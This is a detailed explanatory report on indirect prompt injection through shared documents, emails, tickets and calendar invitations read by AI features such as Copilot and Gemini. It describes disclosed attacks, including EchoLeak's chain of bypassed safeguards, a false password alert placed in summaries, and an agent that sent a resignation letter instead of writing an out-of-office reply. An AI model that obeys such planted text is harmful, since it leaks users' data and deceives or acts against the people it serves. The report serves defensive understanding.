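# Prompt injection through shared documents, comments and email threads read by built-in AI features

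## Shared workplace text and the AI features that read it

Indirect prompt injection means steering an AI system by writing text that it will later read. In workplace software, the text may be in a document comment, an email or a support ticket. Its author words it so that a language model treats it as an instruction instead of as material to work on. A colleague who then asks for a summary, or opens an inbox the AI has sorted, has done nothing careless and may never see the passage that changed the result.

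The technique requires a shared surface to write on and an embedded AI feature that reads it. A shared surface is any place in software where several people can write text that others, or an AI feature, will read, such as comments, documents, email threads, tickets, issues in a software tracker and calendar entries. A mailbox is among the most open, since anyone who knows the address can add to it. An embedded AI feature is a language-model function inside an application that takes in the application's content, on request or automatically.

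### Summarisers, classifiers and routers

A summariser, such as the one in Gmail, condenses content for a human reader. Users of Gmail's mobile app used to tap a button to summarise a thread. Google's *New Gemini summary cards now available in the Gmail app* (2025) announced that summaries would appear automatically at the top of longer threads and messages with several replies. Each new reply feeds into the summary, so anyone who can reply to the thread can contribute to the first thing its reader sees.

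A classifier gives content a label or score, such as "spam", "urgent" or "8 out of 10". In Outlook, Microsoft's assistant Copilot can rate each incoming email as high, normal or low priority. According to Microsoft's *Prioritize my inbox*, the rating depends on factors including the people on the thread, their job titles and the content of the email, which the sender writes. Users can add their own criteria in plain phrases, for example, that mail from a manager is important.

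A router decides where content goes next or which action follows. Atlassian, whose product Jira tracks work and support requests, offers one for service desks. Atlassian's *Work with Request Router* describes how it analyses a request's details, comments and customer sentiment to suggest a type, urgency and priority. A company can run it inside automation rules that use its response in the next step. Atlassian says on its product page that the agent sends each request to the correct queue or assignee. The support-software company Zendesk uses a model to label each ticket by intent, language and sentiment, and companies can use those labels to route tickets to teams automatically. A classifier combined with an ordinary rule therefore works as a router, and anyone who can influence a ticket's label can affect where it is sent.

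Real products combine these functions. The Outlook classifier also replaces the first line of an email in the message list with a short summary. Atlassian's router can summarise a work item and post the result as a comment, which puts model output back into shared text. It is still useful to distinguish the three functions because they fail differently. A bad summary misleads a person who might still check the original, a bad label can keep that person from opening it, and a bad routing decision may take effect before anyone reviews it.

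### What the model receives

A model's context is the single sequence of text it receives for one run, which combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any fetched content. A company's files are far too long to fit, so applications use retrieval, searching for passages relevant to the question and fetching only those. Many applications also let the model make tool calls. The model writes a structured request, such as one to send an email or change a ticket's priority, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the context. Chu notes that these results typically come back "without explicit trust marking" (*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, 2026).

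### One comment, from writing to answer

Suppose a contractor with permission to comment on a company's project plan writes that delivery will slip by two weeks. The next day, a manager asks the company's assistant when delivery is due. Readers can piece together how the comment could reach the assistant's answer from Google's public documentation on how software stores comments and Microsoft's on what happens next, though products differ in the details.

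Google's *REST Resource* page for Drive comments lists the fields in a comment's record: the author (without an email address), the times of creation and last change, the plain text, the passage the comment refers to, and the replies in order. The record has no field for who may see the comment, which depends on the file's sharing settings. Platforms vary in how much of this information they keep, but when the comment is first stored, the software can easily tell the contractor's words from the manager's.

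A connector, which is a program that brings content from one system into another, then fetches the text. Microsoft's *Import external content* describes three parts of each imported item: the content, as plain text or HTML; properties, such as who created the item and when it last changed; and an access control list, which names the people and groups who may open it. Microsoft's *Ensure secure access with access control list* explains that the connector builds this list from the permissions in the original system, so that only people with access there get access to the copy. In guidance on connectors that copy files out of Microsoft 365 into other companies' stores, Microsoft warns that there is a period after a permission is withdrawn when the copy does not yet reflect the change.

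Read permissions determine who may read an item, but for prompt injection it matters more who could write its contents, and the two groups can differ greatly. A file that only ten employees may open can still contain a paragraph that one of them pasted from a customer's email.

When the manager's question arrives, the application searches an index of such items. Microsoft engineers describe an index that stores the allowed users and groups with each document and filters by them when a query is made. The search returns extracts from the items that pass the filter. Microsoft's *Retrieve grounding data* documents an interface that lets outside developers run this kind of search on Microsoft 365 content. The developer's program sends a question of up to 1,500 characters and receives up to 25 results, each with a file's address and the passages that best match, scored for relevance. The results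 include the file's author only if the developer requests it, since "By default, no metadata is returned." Even then, the name given is the file's author, so a sentence that someone else added would be attributed to the wrong person. The sample responses include a file's sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", even where the author is missing.

At this step, the application usually keeps only the text of the passage and drops the other fields, including author and visibility. The permission check has already established that this manager may read the passage, but information about who else could read or edit it is usually lost too. "Usually" is a judgement based on documented defaults and Chu's account of common practice, since nobody has counted how many products do this. An interface for outside developers also does not show what Copilot itself passes to its model. Developers can avoid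 at least part of the loss by requesting the author and writing the name into the context.

Next the application combines the developer's standing instructions, the manager's question and the contractor's sentence into one sequence. *Silent Egress* (2026), a paper about assistants that automatically fetch web pages, calls the result "context flattening". Outside content sits beside the user's and developer's instructions, which weakens the difference in privilege that the designers intended. A comment that arrives through a connector is in the same position as a fetched web page. Because of how models process text, they do not reliably keep the parts of the sequence separate once they are combined.

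The model answers that delivery is two weeks late. The application displays the answer or acts on it, perhaps by moving a calendar entry or emailing the client. If an action later looks wrong, its cause is hard to trace. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a plain log may show that an assistant fetched a web page and later called an email tool, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

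Nothing in this example caused harm. The manager wanted the contractor's news and got it. An assistant that ignored comments would have given the wrong date, so the remedy cannot simply be to keep other people's text away from the model. The model has to use that text as information without following it as instructions, but by the time the text reaches the model, little remains to distinguish the two.

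### The attack and its origin

If the contractor had addressed a sentence to the model instead of to colleagues, it would have reached the model the same way. This would be indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in content that a model later reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction into the model's input. In the indirect form, the attacker is someone else, and their text comes in with the content when the victim makes an ordinary request or when an automatic trigger, such as an incoming email, starts the feature.

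Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea that someone other than the user could prompt the model. Earlier research had mostly considered users attacking a model directly, to get round its restrictions or extract its hidden instructions. Greshake and colleagues argued that applications which feed retrieved text to a model blur the line between data and instructions, so that processing a stranger's text becomes comparable to running a stranger's program. They demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat (then running on GPT-4), code-completion tools and their own test applications. In one attack, the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser followed text on the open page that the human reader could not see.

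Early research on prompt injection already considered workplace text. Greshake and colleagues noted that attackers could deliver an injection through personal files and documentation that a model retrieves, or through emails processed by a spam detector, personal assistant or AI-equipped mail client. They warned of false summaries of other people's documents and emails, and described how a mail client that can read and send email could pass an injection on to further victims, as a computer worm does. The demonstrations were qualitative and the models are long out of date, so the paper is good evidence that the attack is possible but no evidence of how often it works now.

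### Who the attacker is

The relevant attacker for a shared surface can write to it but cannot change the model, the developer's instructions, the user's request, or how retrieval selects passages, and cannot give the feature new tools or permissions. This attacker could be a customer who opens a ticket, a stranger who sends an email, a guest with comment access, or an employee with a grievance. The definition excludes anyone who uses a stolen password, tampers with the model, or tries to trick an assistant on their own account.

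A company that sorts people only into insiders and outsiders will miss that an employee's authority over an AI assistant should depend on how the employee's text reaches it. Chu distinguishes external attackers, who have no access to the system and can only place content where the system will read it, from semi-trusted attackers, who have legitimate but limited access. An employee who asks the assistant a question belongs to the second group. When the assistant reads that employee's comment to answer someone else, the comment should have no more authority over the assistant than a stranger's email would.

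An attacker who can only write a comment in a shared document may still be able to achieve a lot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, in which a seller can write only the content attached to its own product and knows nothing about the user whose personal assistant will read it. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the seller's text raised the share of cases in which the user chose its product in all 18 combinations of test environment and simulated user, with average gains of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments. Language models played the users, and the product always met the user's basic requirements, so the size of the effect would not carry over to an office. But the assistant supplied the private knowledge of the user that the seller lacked, and an assistant with access to a company's files could do the same for the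 writer of a comment.

Attackers vary in how much they know. Some will paste in a line they found online, while others will have an account on the same product and time to experiment. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces is called an adaptive attack.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Reasoning about the path a comment takes shows that a stranger's words can reach the model unmarked, but not whether the model will obey them. Disclosures, in which researchers or vendors report a flaw in a named product, answer that second question for one product at one date. They are a poor guide to how often models obey such text, because researchers choose their targets and seldom publish failed attempts, and the vendor may since have fixed the flaw.

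Experiments usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model follows the injected instructions. Experimenters can change one thing at a time to find out what raises or lowers this rate. The result applies to the models and attacks tested, often in a simulated office. Field observation, which involves searching real web pages, mail or logs for injected text, shows what people actually attempt. It tends to show less about which attempts succeeded, and it misses attacks that nobody noticed. Tests of defences measure how much a safeguard reduces the success rate and how much it reduces the useful work the system does. These tests deserve the most weight when the attacks were adaptive.

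These bodies of evidence are too rarely considered together. Chu reviewed 116 papers on AI agent security and acknowledges that the search method systematically left out vendor advisories, hacker conference talks and reports from teams that companies ask to attack their own systems. Much of the public information about flaws in email and document assistants appeared in those sources.

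## Why write access becomes influence over the AI feature

People can steer a workplace AI feature without finding a bug, because of how companies build these features. The application joins everyone's text into one sequence, the feature acts with more permissions than many of the people whose text it reads, and some of that text never appears on the human reader's screen. Each of these has an ordinary engineering reason, which is why so many products are exposed.

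### One sequence with no term for the source

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, write the step that assembles the prompt as

P = Combine(T, C, f(I))

I is the user's request, such as the manager's question about the delivery date, and f(I) is the instruction the application builds from it. C is the fetched content, here the contractor's comment, and T is the developer's template. Combine joins f(I), C and T into P, the prompt that goes to the model. The attacker controls only part of C, but the model doesn't receive C separately from the rest of P, so it can't handle C differently.

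The model cuts P into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. An operation called attention then sets how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. The current token supplies a query vector q, an earlier token supplies a key vector k, and the score for the pair is

q·k / √d

The dot product q·k is large when the two vectors match well, and d is the number of entries in each. The model turns these scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to blend in information from the earlier tokens. Zhang and colleagues point out that the score depends only on content. It has no term for whether a token came from the developer, the user or a stranger, and they propose adding one.

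The formula is a little less conclusive than it seems, because real models also take in each token's position, and a token's vector comes to reflect the text around it. A model can therefore infer from a heading or a marker that a passage belongs to an email, and developers train models to do this. But this inference depends on the wording and layout of P, some of which the attacker wrote. The model may well behave correctly on most inputs, though the design doesn't guarantee it.

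In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, argues that language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. In that attack, someone types a database command into a form field, and a careless application passes it to the database, which runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database can never interpret the data as a command. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", with no underlying difference between data and instructions that a similar fix could enforce.

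### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with wide permissions that someone with narrower permissions tricks into acting for them. The sender of an email cannot open the recipient's files or send messages in the recipient's name, but the recipient's assistant can do both. An ordinary permission check does not prevent this misuse, because the request comes from the recipient's assistant and the recipient is allowed to make it.

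OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration of this on the company's browser agent. An automated attacker that OpenAI had built for testing placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply. The sender of such an email doesn't need permission to send anything from the user's account.

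When a feature runs automatically, an attacker may gain the use of the operator's permissions instead of a reader's. A company might run its ticket router under an account that can change any ticket in the queue, while a customer can change only their own.

Programmers can fix most confused deputies by making the program check whose request it is serving. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they can't reliably make that check once several people's text has gone into one prompt. He recommends a rule from an exchange between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. A model reading email from strangers would then have no access to privileged tools. The drawback is that a single customer in a long thread with twelve participants could make the assistant lose access to the company's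 files.

Permissions do not cover every kind of influence. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, a seller's text steered a shopper's assistant without adding permissions or changing any facts about the products. The assistant did things it was allowed to do, but for the seller's benefit. Wang and colleagues argue that permission to publish content does not include authority to direct someone else's agent.

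### What the human reader does not see

A model may read text that a person viewing the same document doesn't see, because software usually extracts the document's text and discards much of its formatting before passing it to the model. Text in the same colour as the page can come out like any other text. Depending on the extractor, so can markup comments, which browsers don't display, and metadata such as image descriptions.

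David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trick used against chatbots that answer from a company's stored documents. The attacker submits a product review or support ticket through the normal channel, containing instructions that human reviewers cannot see. One such document can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

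Hiding the text keeps colleagues from noticing and deleting it, but attackers can often succeed without hiding it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 email, reported by outside researchers, that was written as a routine follow-up about a restructuring. Its action items included a claim that the recipient's assistant was authorized to submit an employee's details to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time with one particular user request. An email like this could go unnoticed in plain view, because a person who relies on an AI summary may never open it.

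### Instructing the model and misleading it

Hostile text can give the model an instruction, as the hidden line in the CV does, or it can act as misleading evidence. If a customer falsely writes that a hospital's systems are down, a classifier that rates the ticket urgent is working correctly from bad information. A less obvious way to mislead the model is padding, where the writer surrounds a scam with harmless text, as some real phishing emails do, so that the whole message looks more like ordinary mail.

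Security writers do not always distinguish prompt injection from attacks that mislead a model without giving it instructions. Willison (2026) classified an exploit as prompt injection in August, then agreed with a commenter who pointed out that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website involved. He settled on the term "confused environment attack" because what the agent found in its environment had misled it.

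The distinction determines which defences can help. Zhang and colleagues sort existing ones into prompts that fence off outside text, detectors that flag suspicious text, and fine-tuning, which is further training that teaches the model to resist injections. Fencing and fine-tuning are mainly aimed at instructions. Zhang and colleagues' own defence aims to prevent untrusted text from having any "instruction-level" influence on the output, though the text may still influence it as information. Even a defence that achieved this perfectly would let the false report of a hospital outage through, because the company installed the feature to read claims out of tickets.

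Detectors can catch some misleading text. Padding may leave a pattern that a detector can learn, but a short, plausible lie leaves very little to detect. OpenAI argues that screening for attacks that use social engineering, the manipulation of people through pretexts and false claims, becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The attack in the restructuring email combined an instruction with deception, since the instruction depended on a false claim of authority.

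Checking a claim against another record, such as the status page of a service that is supposedly down, can expose misleading text just as it can expose a person's lie. Knowing who wrote the text also helps. Limits on what the feature can do are useful because they hold however the model went wrong. OpenAI compares this to customer support, where a company expects customers to sometimes deceive its staff, so it uses separate software to cap the refunds staff can give.

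### What the attacker gains from each feature

A summariser gives an attacker the most freedom over wording because its output is open-ended. Hostile text can make it add a false statement, omit an inconvenient one or insert a link.

A classifier may only choose among three priority levels, which is too little output to contain a stolen file. But that one label is all someone needs if they want an interview or a place at the front of the queue. The direct effect is often limited to the attacker's own item, although it harms other people when an approved CV displaces a better one. Shared threads expose more people to the effect, because one participant's reply could lower the priority of a conversation that the others need to see.

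The damage an attacker can do through a ticket router depends on which actions it can trigger. David C describes the worst case for any system that calls tools as whatever would happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. A router that can only choose among five queues can at worst send a ticket to the wrong one. With the same model and the same injected text, the company is exposed to much more if the router can issue refunds or close accounts.

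### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data when a system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Email access supplies the first two, since a mailbox holds private messages and anyone can write to it. A tool that loads an image from a web address can provide the third by passing information to whoever runs that address, and so can a link that the user clicks. EchoLeak, in which one email made Microsoft Copilot leak files (according to course slides from UT Austin), had all three elements.

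Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found flaws of this kind, and says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by removing the model's means of sending data to an attacker. After such a fix, the model could still follow instructions in the attacker's text.

The trifecta tests for data theft, and a pure classifier can pass that test and still do harm. A company that audits its AI features only for the trifecta could therefore approve every classifier it owns. The CV screener needs no private data beyond the applications and sends nothing outside, yet the applicant's hidden line can change the score. Security engineers would call this a loss of integrity, whereas the trifecta concerns confidentiality. The resignation letter was also an integrity failure, since the damage did not depend on anybody learning a secret. OpenAI uses a broader pair of terms: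 a source, through which the attacker can influence the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In those terms, the screener's sink is the score.

### Ten thousand tickets

A low success rate per attempt can still add up. Suppose a company's classifier reads 10,000 tickets, 0.1% of them are hostile, and a hostile ticket succeeds 5% of the time. The chance that any given ticket is both hostile and successful is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. The chance of at least one success is

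1 − (1 − 0.00005)^10,000 ≈ 0.39

The company should expect about ten hostile tickets. If each has a 5% chance of succeeding, that means 0.5 successful attacks on average. These numbers are illustrative, but a filter that caught 95% of attacks would also let 5% through. Willison notes that vendors advertise catch rates like this, and that in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade".

At rates this low, the chance of at least one successful injection depends on the product of ticket volume, the share of tickets that are hostile, and the success rate. If the success rate falls to 0.5%, that chance drops to about 5%, but for a company with 100,000 tickets it is back at 39%.

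Measured success rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes its results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If the 15 attacks were independent, the success rates per attempt would be about 0.16% and 17%. In the ticket example, the chance of at least one success would then be about 1.5% for Gemini and 82% for Nemotron. Both figures may be too high for an ordinary service desk, because the typical hostile ticket is probably weaker than Gray Swan's attacks, some of which come from public contests with prize money.

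These calculations assume that each ticket succeeds or fails independently of the others. If all ten hostile tickets contain the same text and the model always reacts to it in the same way, they amount to a single attempt. The chance of at least one success falls to about 5%, but if the text works, all ten tickets succeed. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) reports research suggesting that such repetition is common among automated attacks. One attack tool produced 7,132 working injections and another 4,282, and the researchers believe that many were rewordings of a few tricks.

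An attacker who can see how the company handled the first ticket can improve the second, so the success rate rises with each attempt. Attackers also differ in skill, so tickets by the same person tend to succeed or fail together. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, 4,508 people attacked AI models and only 1,179 of them succeeded even once. A stored document can also get more than one try, because models do not respond identically every time. Each time the feature reads the document therefore counts as an attempt.

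Filtering at this volume also delays harmless tickets. Ahmed and colleagues combined input screening, a ranking of instruction sources and output checks. Their system cut the attack success rate across three older models from 71.4% to 11.3%, but it flagged 4.8% of harmless inputs. At that rate, a company that received 10,000 tickets, ten of them malicious, would hold up about 480 harmless ones.

### Whether training can remove the flaw

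David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He thinks it is worth training a model to prefer instructions over commands found in data, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between the two. He advises companies to design systems that reduce the impact of attacks, and says that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. His worry comes from the history of SQL injection, where attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites, and it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a group that ranks software security risks, was still describing prompt injection as an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

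OpenAI conceded much of this two weeks after the NCSC post. It wrote that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It disagrees about how far training can reduce the risk. The company trained a model to attack its browser agent by trial and error, letting it test each idea in a simulator and study the agent's reasoning before choosing an attack. It then trained the agent against the attacks that worked. In March 2026, OpenAI added that most attacks it knew of on ChatGPT fail because safety training makes the agent refuse, and that it expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human would. Neither post gives success rates from before and after the training, so outsiders cannot tell how much the training helped.

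The Decoder objected that comparing prompt injection to scams shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to recognise a scam but only the developer can fix prompt injection. That complaint about responsibility is fair, but it leaves open whether developers can fix prompt injection.

In a more direct test, covered by Help Net Security, teams from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology retrained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the output of the two attack tools, then tried three attacks it had not seen. They found that more training data of the wrong kind can leave a model easier to hijack. Attackers hijacked up to 19 of 40 tasks with the version trained on the larger collection, compared with 11 for the other. The rates are high by design because the researchers picked tasks that were known weak spots, but three of their four setups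 showed the same pattern.

The PIPETTE training method rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, off-the-shelf attacks on a standard set of agent tasks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, and the retrained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95% compared with 61.86%). Attackers who rewrote their injections over around 250 tries still exploited up to 10% of the weak spots.

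Training can evidently make successful attacks rare without ruining the feature. But the success rate still depends on how hard the attacker tries, which is not true of a parameterised query. OpenAI can reply that companies already rely on staff who have no guarantee against deception either. That comparison holds for a feature whose mistakes are small and easy to reverse. It is weaker for one that can move money, because an attacker can often rehearse privately on the same model the company uses, which is not possible with an employee.

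## Disclosed flaws in email and document assistants

Since 2024, security researchers testing commercial assistants have used emails, shared files and calendar invitations to put false warnings into summaries and, in the worst cases, to take private data out of a company or open the windows of someone's home.

### False warnings in summaries

*New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation* (Martin and Yeung, 2024) reports the security company HiddenLayer's tests of Google's Gemini assistant in the side panels of Gmail, Slides and Drive. Martin and Yeung sent themselves an email with instructions in white text. When they asked Gemini about a holiday itinerary, it warned of a compromised password and gave the address of a fake reset page. Anyone who knew the user's email address could have sent such a message. The attack's only output was the answer on the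 screen, so it depended on the user believing the warning and visiting the page.

The researchers also injected instructions through shared files. In Slides, they put the instructions in the speaker notes, and Gemini summarised the presentation automatically when someone opened it. In Drive, text in one document replaced the summary of another. A document shared from a second account also controlled an answer after the researchers gave the document a name that matched the question. Google closed the Gmail report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and gave a similar response about Slides.

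Microsoft responded differently to a related finding in 2026. For *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, the security company Permiso added instructions to the end of an email and asked Copilot to summarise it in three places. The Summarize button in Outlook refused when the injection was obvious, but it became less predictable with longer, more realistic emails. Outlook's Copilot chat pane was usually more cautious, although in some email programs it followed the hidden instructions. Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings program, was the most likely to produce a normal summary with the attacker's text at the end. Permiso published no counts, so this ranking may rest on only a few trials. If the ranking holds, a user who gets a refusal in Outlook and tries again in Teams is more likely to receive a summary containing the attacker's text.

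The attacker's text could be a security alert with a link. It appeared in Copilot's own panel and formatting, so it looked like a notice from Microsoft. Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher who found the flaw, told eSecurity Planet that people have learned to distrust suspicious emails but not AI summaries. "The attacker just needs the assistant to speak with authority," he said, as quoted in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026). This is plausible, but Permiso reports no user experiment measuring how many more people would click.

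In one test, the instructions also made Copilot look up recent Teams messages and put their content into the link. The email's sender had no access to those messages, but could have received them if the recipient had clicked the link. Permiso says the theft might not succeed, depending on the user's permissions and on other security tools, such as link scanners.

Permiso reported the flaw on 23 January 2026. Microsoft reproduced it within five days, finished its fixes on 11 March and published it the next day as CVE-2026-26133, a number in the public catalogue of software flaws. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026), a database entry for the flaw, gives it a severity of 7.1 out of 10 and lists user action as a requirement for the attack. The entry describes the flaw as one that could disclose information, so the leak of Teams messages may have mattered more than the false alert in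 its treatment as a security flaw. The case therefore doesn't establish that vendors now treat every manipulated summary as a security flaw.

### EchoLeak

A year before Permiso's report, Microsoft learned of a more serious flaw in Copilot that could leak data without the user clicking anything. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the security company Aim's research group found it. Only a company's employees can query its Copilot, but Copilot draws its answers from an employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats, and anyone outside the company can send email to that mailbox.

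The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot began with an email from an outsider. The employee who received it did not have to open it, but did have to ask Copilot about a subject the email appeared to cover, such as staff onboarding or leave of absence (SecurityWeek, *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*). Copilot's search then retrieved the email, and the application placed it in the same context as the company's private material. The model followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in that context and write it into the web address of an image. When the answer appeared, the employee's browser automatically requested the image, which sent the information to the attacker's server.

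"Zero-click" here means that the victim did not open the message, follow a link or approve an action, but still had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, assume that an employee will at least occasionally ask for something like a summary of recent mail. That assumption seems reasonable for anyone who has the assistant switched on.

The attacker could take only what was in Copilot's context at that moment. Ravia lists the chat history, anything Copilot had fetched from the company's Microsoft 365 data, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. By this account, a single answer would not have exposed all of a company's files. But the attacker did not need to know what data the company had, because the model selected the most sensitive items itself.

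Four safeguards failed:

- A classifier that screens incoming text for injections did not recognise the email as an attack. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training data for a kind of text that can take almost any topic or tone.
- A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers did not cover every way of writing a link.
- The browser accepted images only from an approved list of domains, but one Microsoft service on the list would fetch material from elsewhere.
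- Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, which might have drawn attention to the strange email. The email's instructions suppressed that reference.

Only the classifier was meant to stop the injection from reaching the model. The link filter and the list of domains were meant to limit the damage if it did, and they failed in ways web developers had known about long before language models. Ravia describes EchoLeak as a chain of traditional flaws and AI flaws, with prompt injection at its core.

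Ravia calls the central fault an "LLM scope violation", in which an instruction from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. This is a form of the confused deputy problem. He argues that a narrow name helps defenders, as the term "stack overflow" helped programmers develop a protection against one kind of memory error.

Ravia also presents EchoLeak as the first practical attack of its kind. Willison (2025), in a post titled *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, instead described it as an extended version of attacks already found in other products. Both descriptions can be right because, according to Ravia, earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at the hostile material or tightly limited what an attacker could extract, and EchoLeak removed both restrictions.

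Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft began fixing it in April and finished in May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June, and both said they knew of no affected customers. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts. This restores a boundary but makes Copilot miss some relevant mail.

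### Why EchoLeak has two severity scores

Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it at 7.5. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public copy of the record, shows where the two assessments differ. Both scorers agreed that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network with little difficulty, without an account or any action by the victim, and both rated the loss of confidentiality as high. But Microsoft also recorded a low loss of integrity and a changed "scope", which means that a flaw in one component harms something under a different security authority. NVD recorded no loss of integrity and an unchanged scope.

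The scoring system adds a figure for how easy the attack is to a figure for its impact, multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the scope changes, and rounds up. Ease of attack came to 3.9 in both cases, so the two calculations are

NVD: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

Changing only the scope would have raised NVD's score to 8.6, so more than half of the gap comes from a judgement about where one system ends and another begins. The record does not include either scorer's reasons. NVD may have regarded Copilot and the files it reads as one system, while Microsoft may have regarded the assistant as separate from the mailbox and files it draws on. That boundary is hard to draw for an assistant whose purpose is to join those things together.

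Ravia disagrees with both scorers about integrity, claiming a "complete compromise". That seems too strong, since the attack did not alter any stored files. But NVD's "none" is also hard to defend, because the email changed the answer the employee saw and concealed one of its sources.

### ReLeak and the fixes that came before it

Cato Networks bought Aim in September 2025, and the same research team kept testing Copilot. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click ways to steal data with an email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the team used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts. As before, an outsider wrote the email, an employee's ordinary request led Copilot to process it, and Microsoft's injection classifier failed to stop the attack. Instructions in the email could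 make Copilot retrieve emails, documents and financial information that the employee had permission to read.

The three attacks sent data out in different ways. One again put the data in the address of an image, and Microsoft's search engine Bing passed it to the attacker's server by fetching that address. Another made Copilot create a document that contained an outside address. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Microsoft's background processes opened this address after the file reached the company's storage, even if the chat had already ended. The last used Copilot's ability to run code. According to Microsoft's documentation, the environment for this code blocked outgoing network traffic, but the researchers still got data out of it. Each route worked independently, and the team did not demonstrate all three together.

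The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers. When the findings were published, only the flaw in the code environment had a full public record, with a severity score of 8.6.

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Their company benefits from that conclusion because it sells protection for AI systems, but the recurrence supports part of it. Microsoft had closed EchoLeak's route, and Copilot had meanwhile gained other abilities that could send data out. The published accounts do not show whether attacks had become harder, because they omit how many attempts the team needed in 2025 and 2026. A tenfold increase, for example, would mean that Microsoft's defences had improved considerably.

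SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw from 2026, is exploited through a crafted link rather than through text in a document or thread that Copilot later reads. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, describes an attack devised by the security company Varonis that could steal emails, meeting details, private files and login codes once the victim clicked the link. It used "parameter-to-prompt injection", in which part of the link's address becomes the assistant's prompt. Controls on shared text would therefore do little against it.

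### Calendar invitations that controlled devices

Gemini can act in other services as well as read from them, so a malicious invitation could do much more than produce a false summary. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair placed instructions in the titles of calendar events, the subject lines of emails and the names of shared files. Anyone who could send the user an invitation, email or file could write this text. The instructions took effect when the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about their events, messages or files.

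The researchers demonstrated 14 scenarios on Gemini's web and mobile applications and on Google Assistant. A calendar invitation could make the assistant delete other events, or switch on a boiler or open the windows in an apartment with connected devices. On Android phones, it could also make the assistant launch a Zoom video call that showed the user to the attacker, or open a web page that revealed the user's location or leaked email subject lines.

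These attacks depended on Gemini's ability to use several connected services in one conversation. The part of Gemini that reads the calendar could not control the windows, but the text it fetched stayed in the conversation and could lead Gemini to use the part that controlled them. Launching an Android application extended the attacks' reach, because the application had its own permissions, such as access to the camera.

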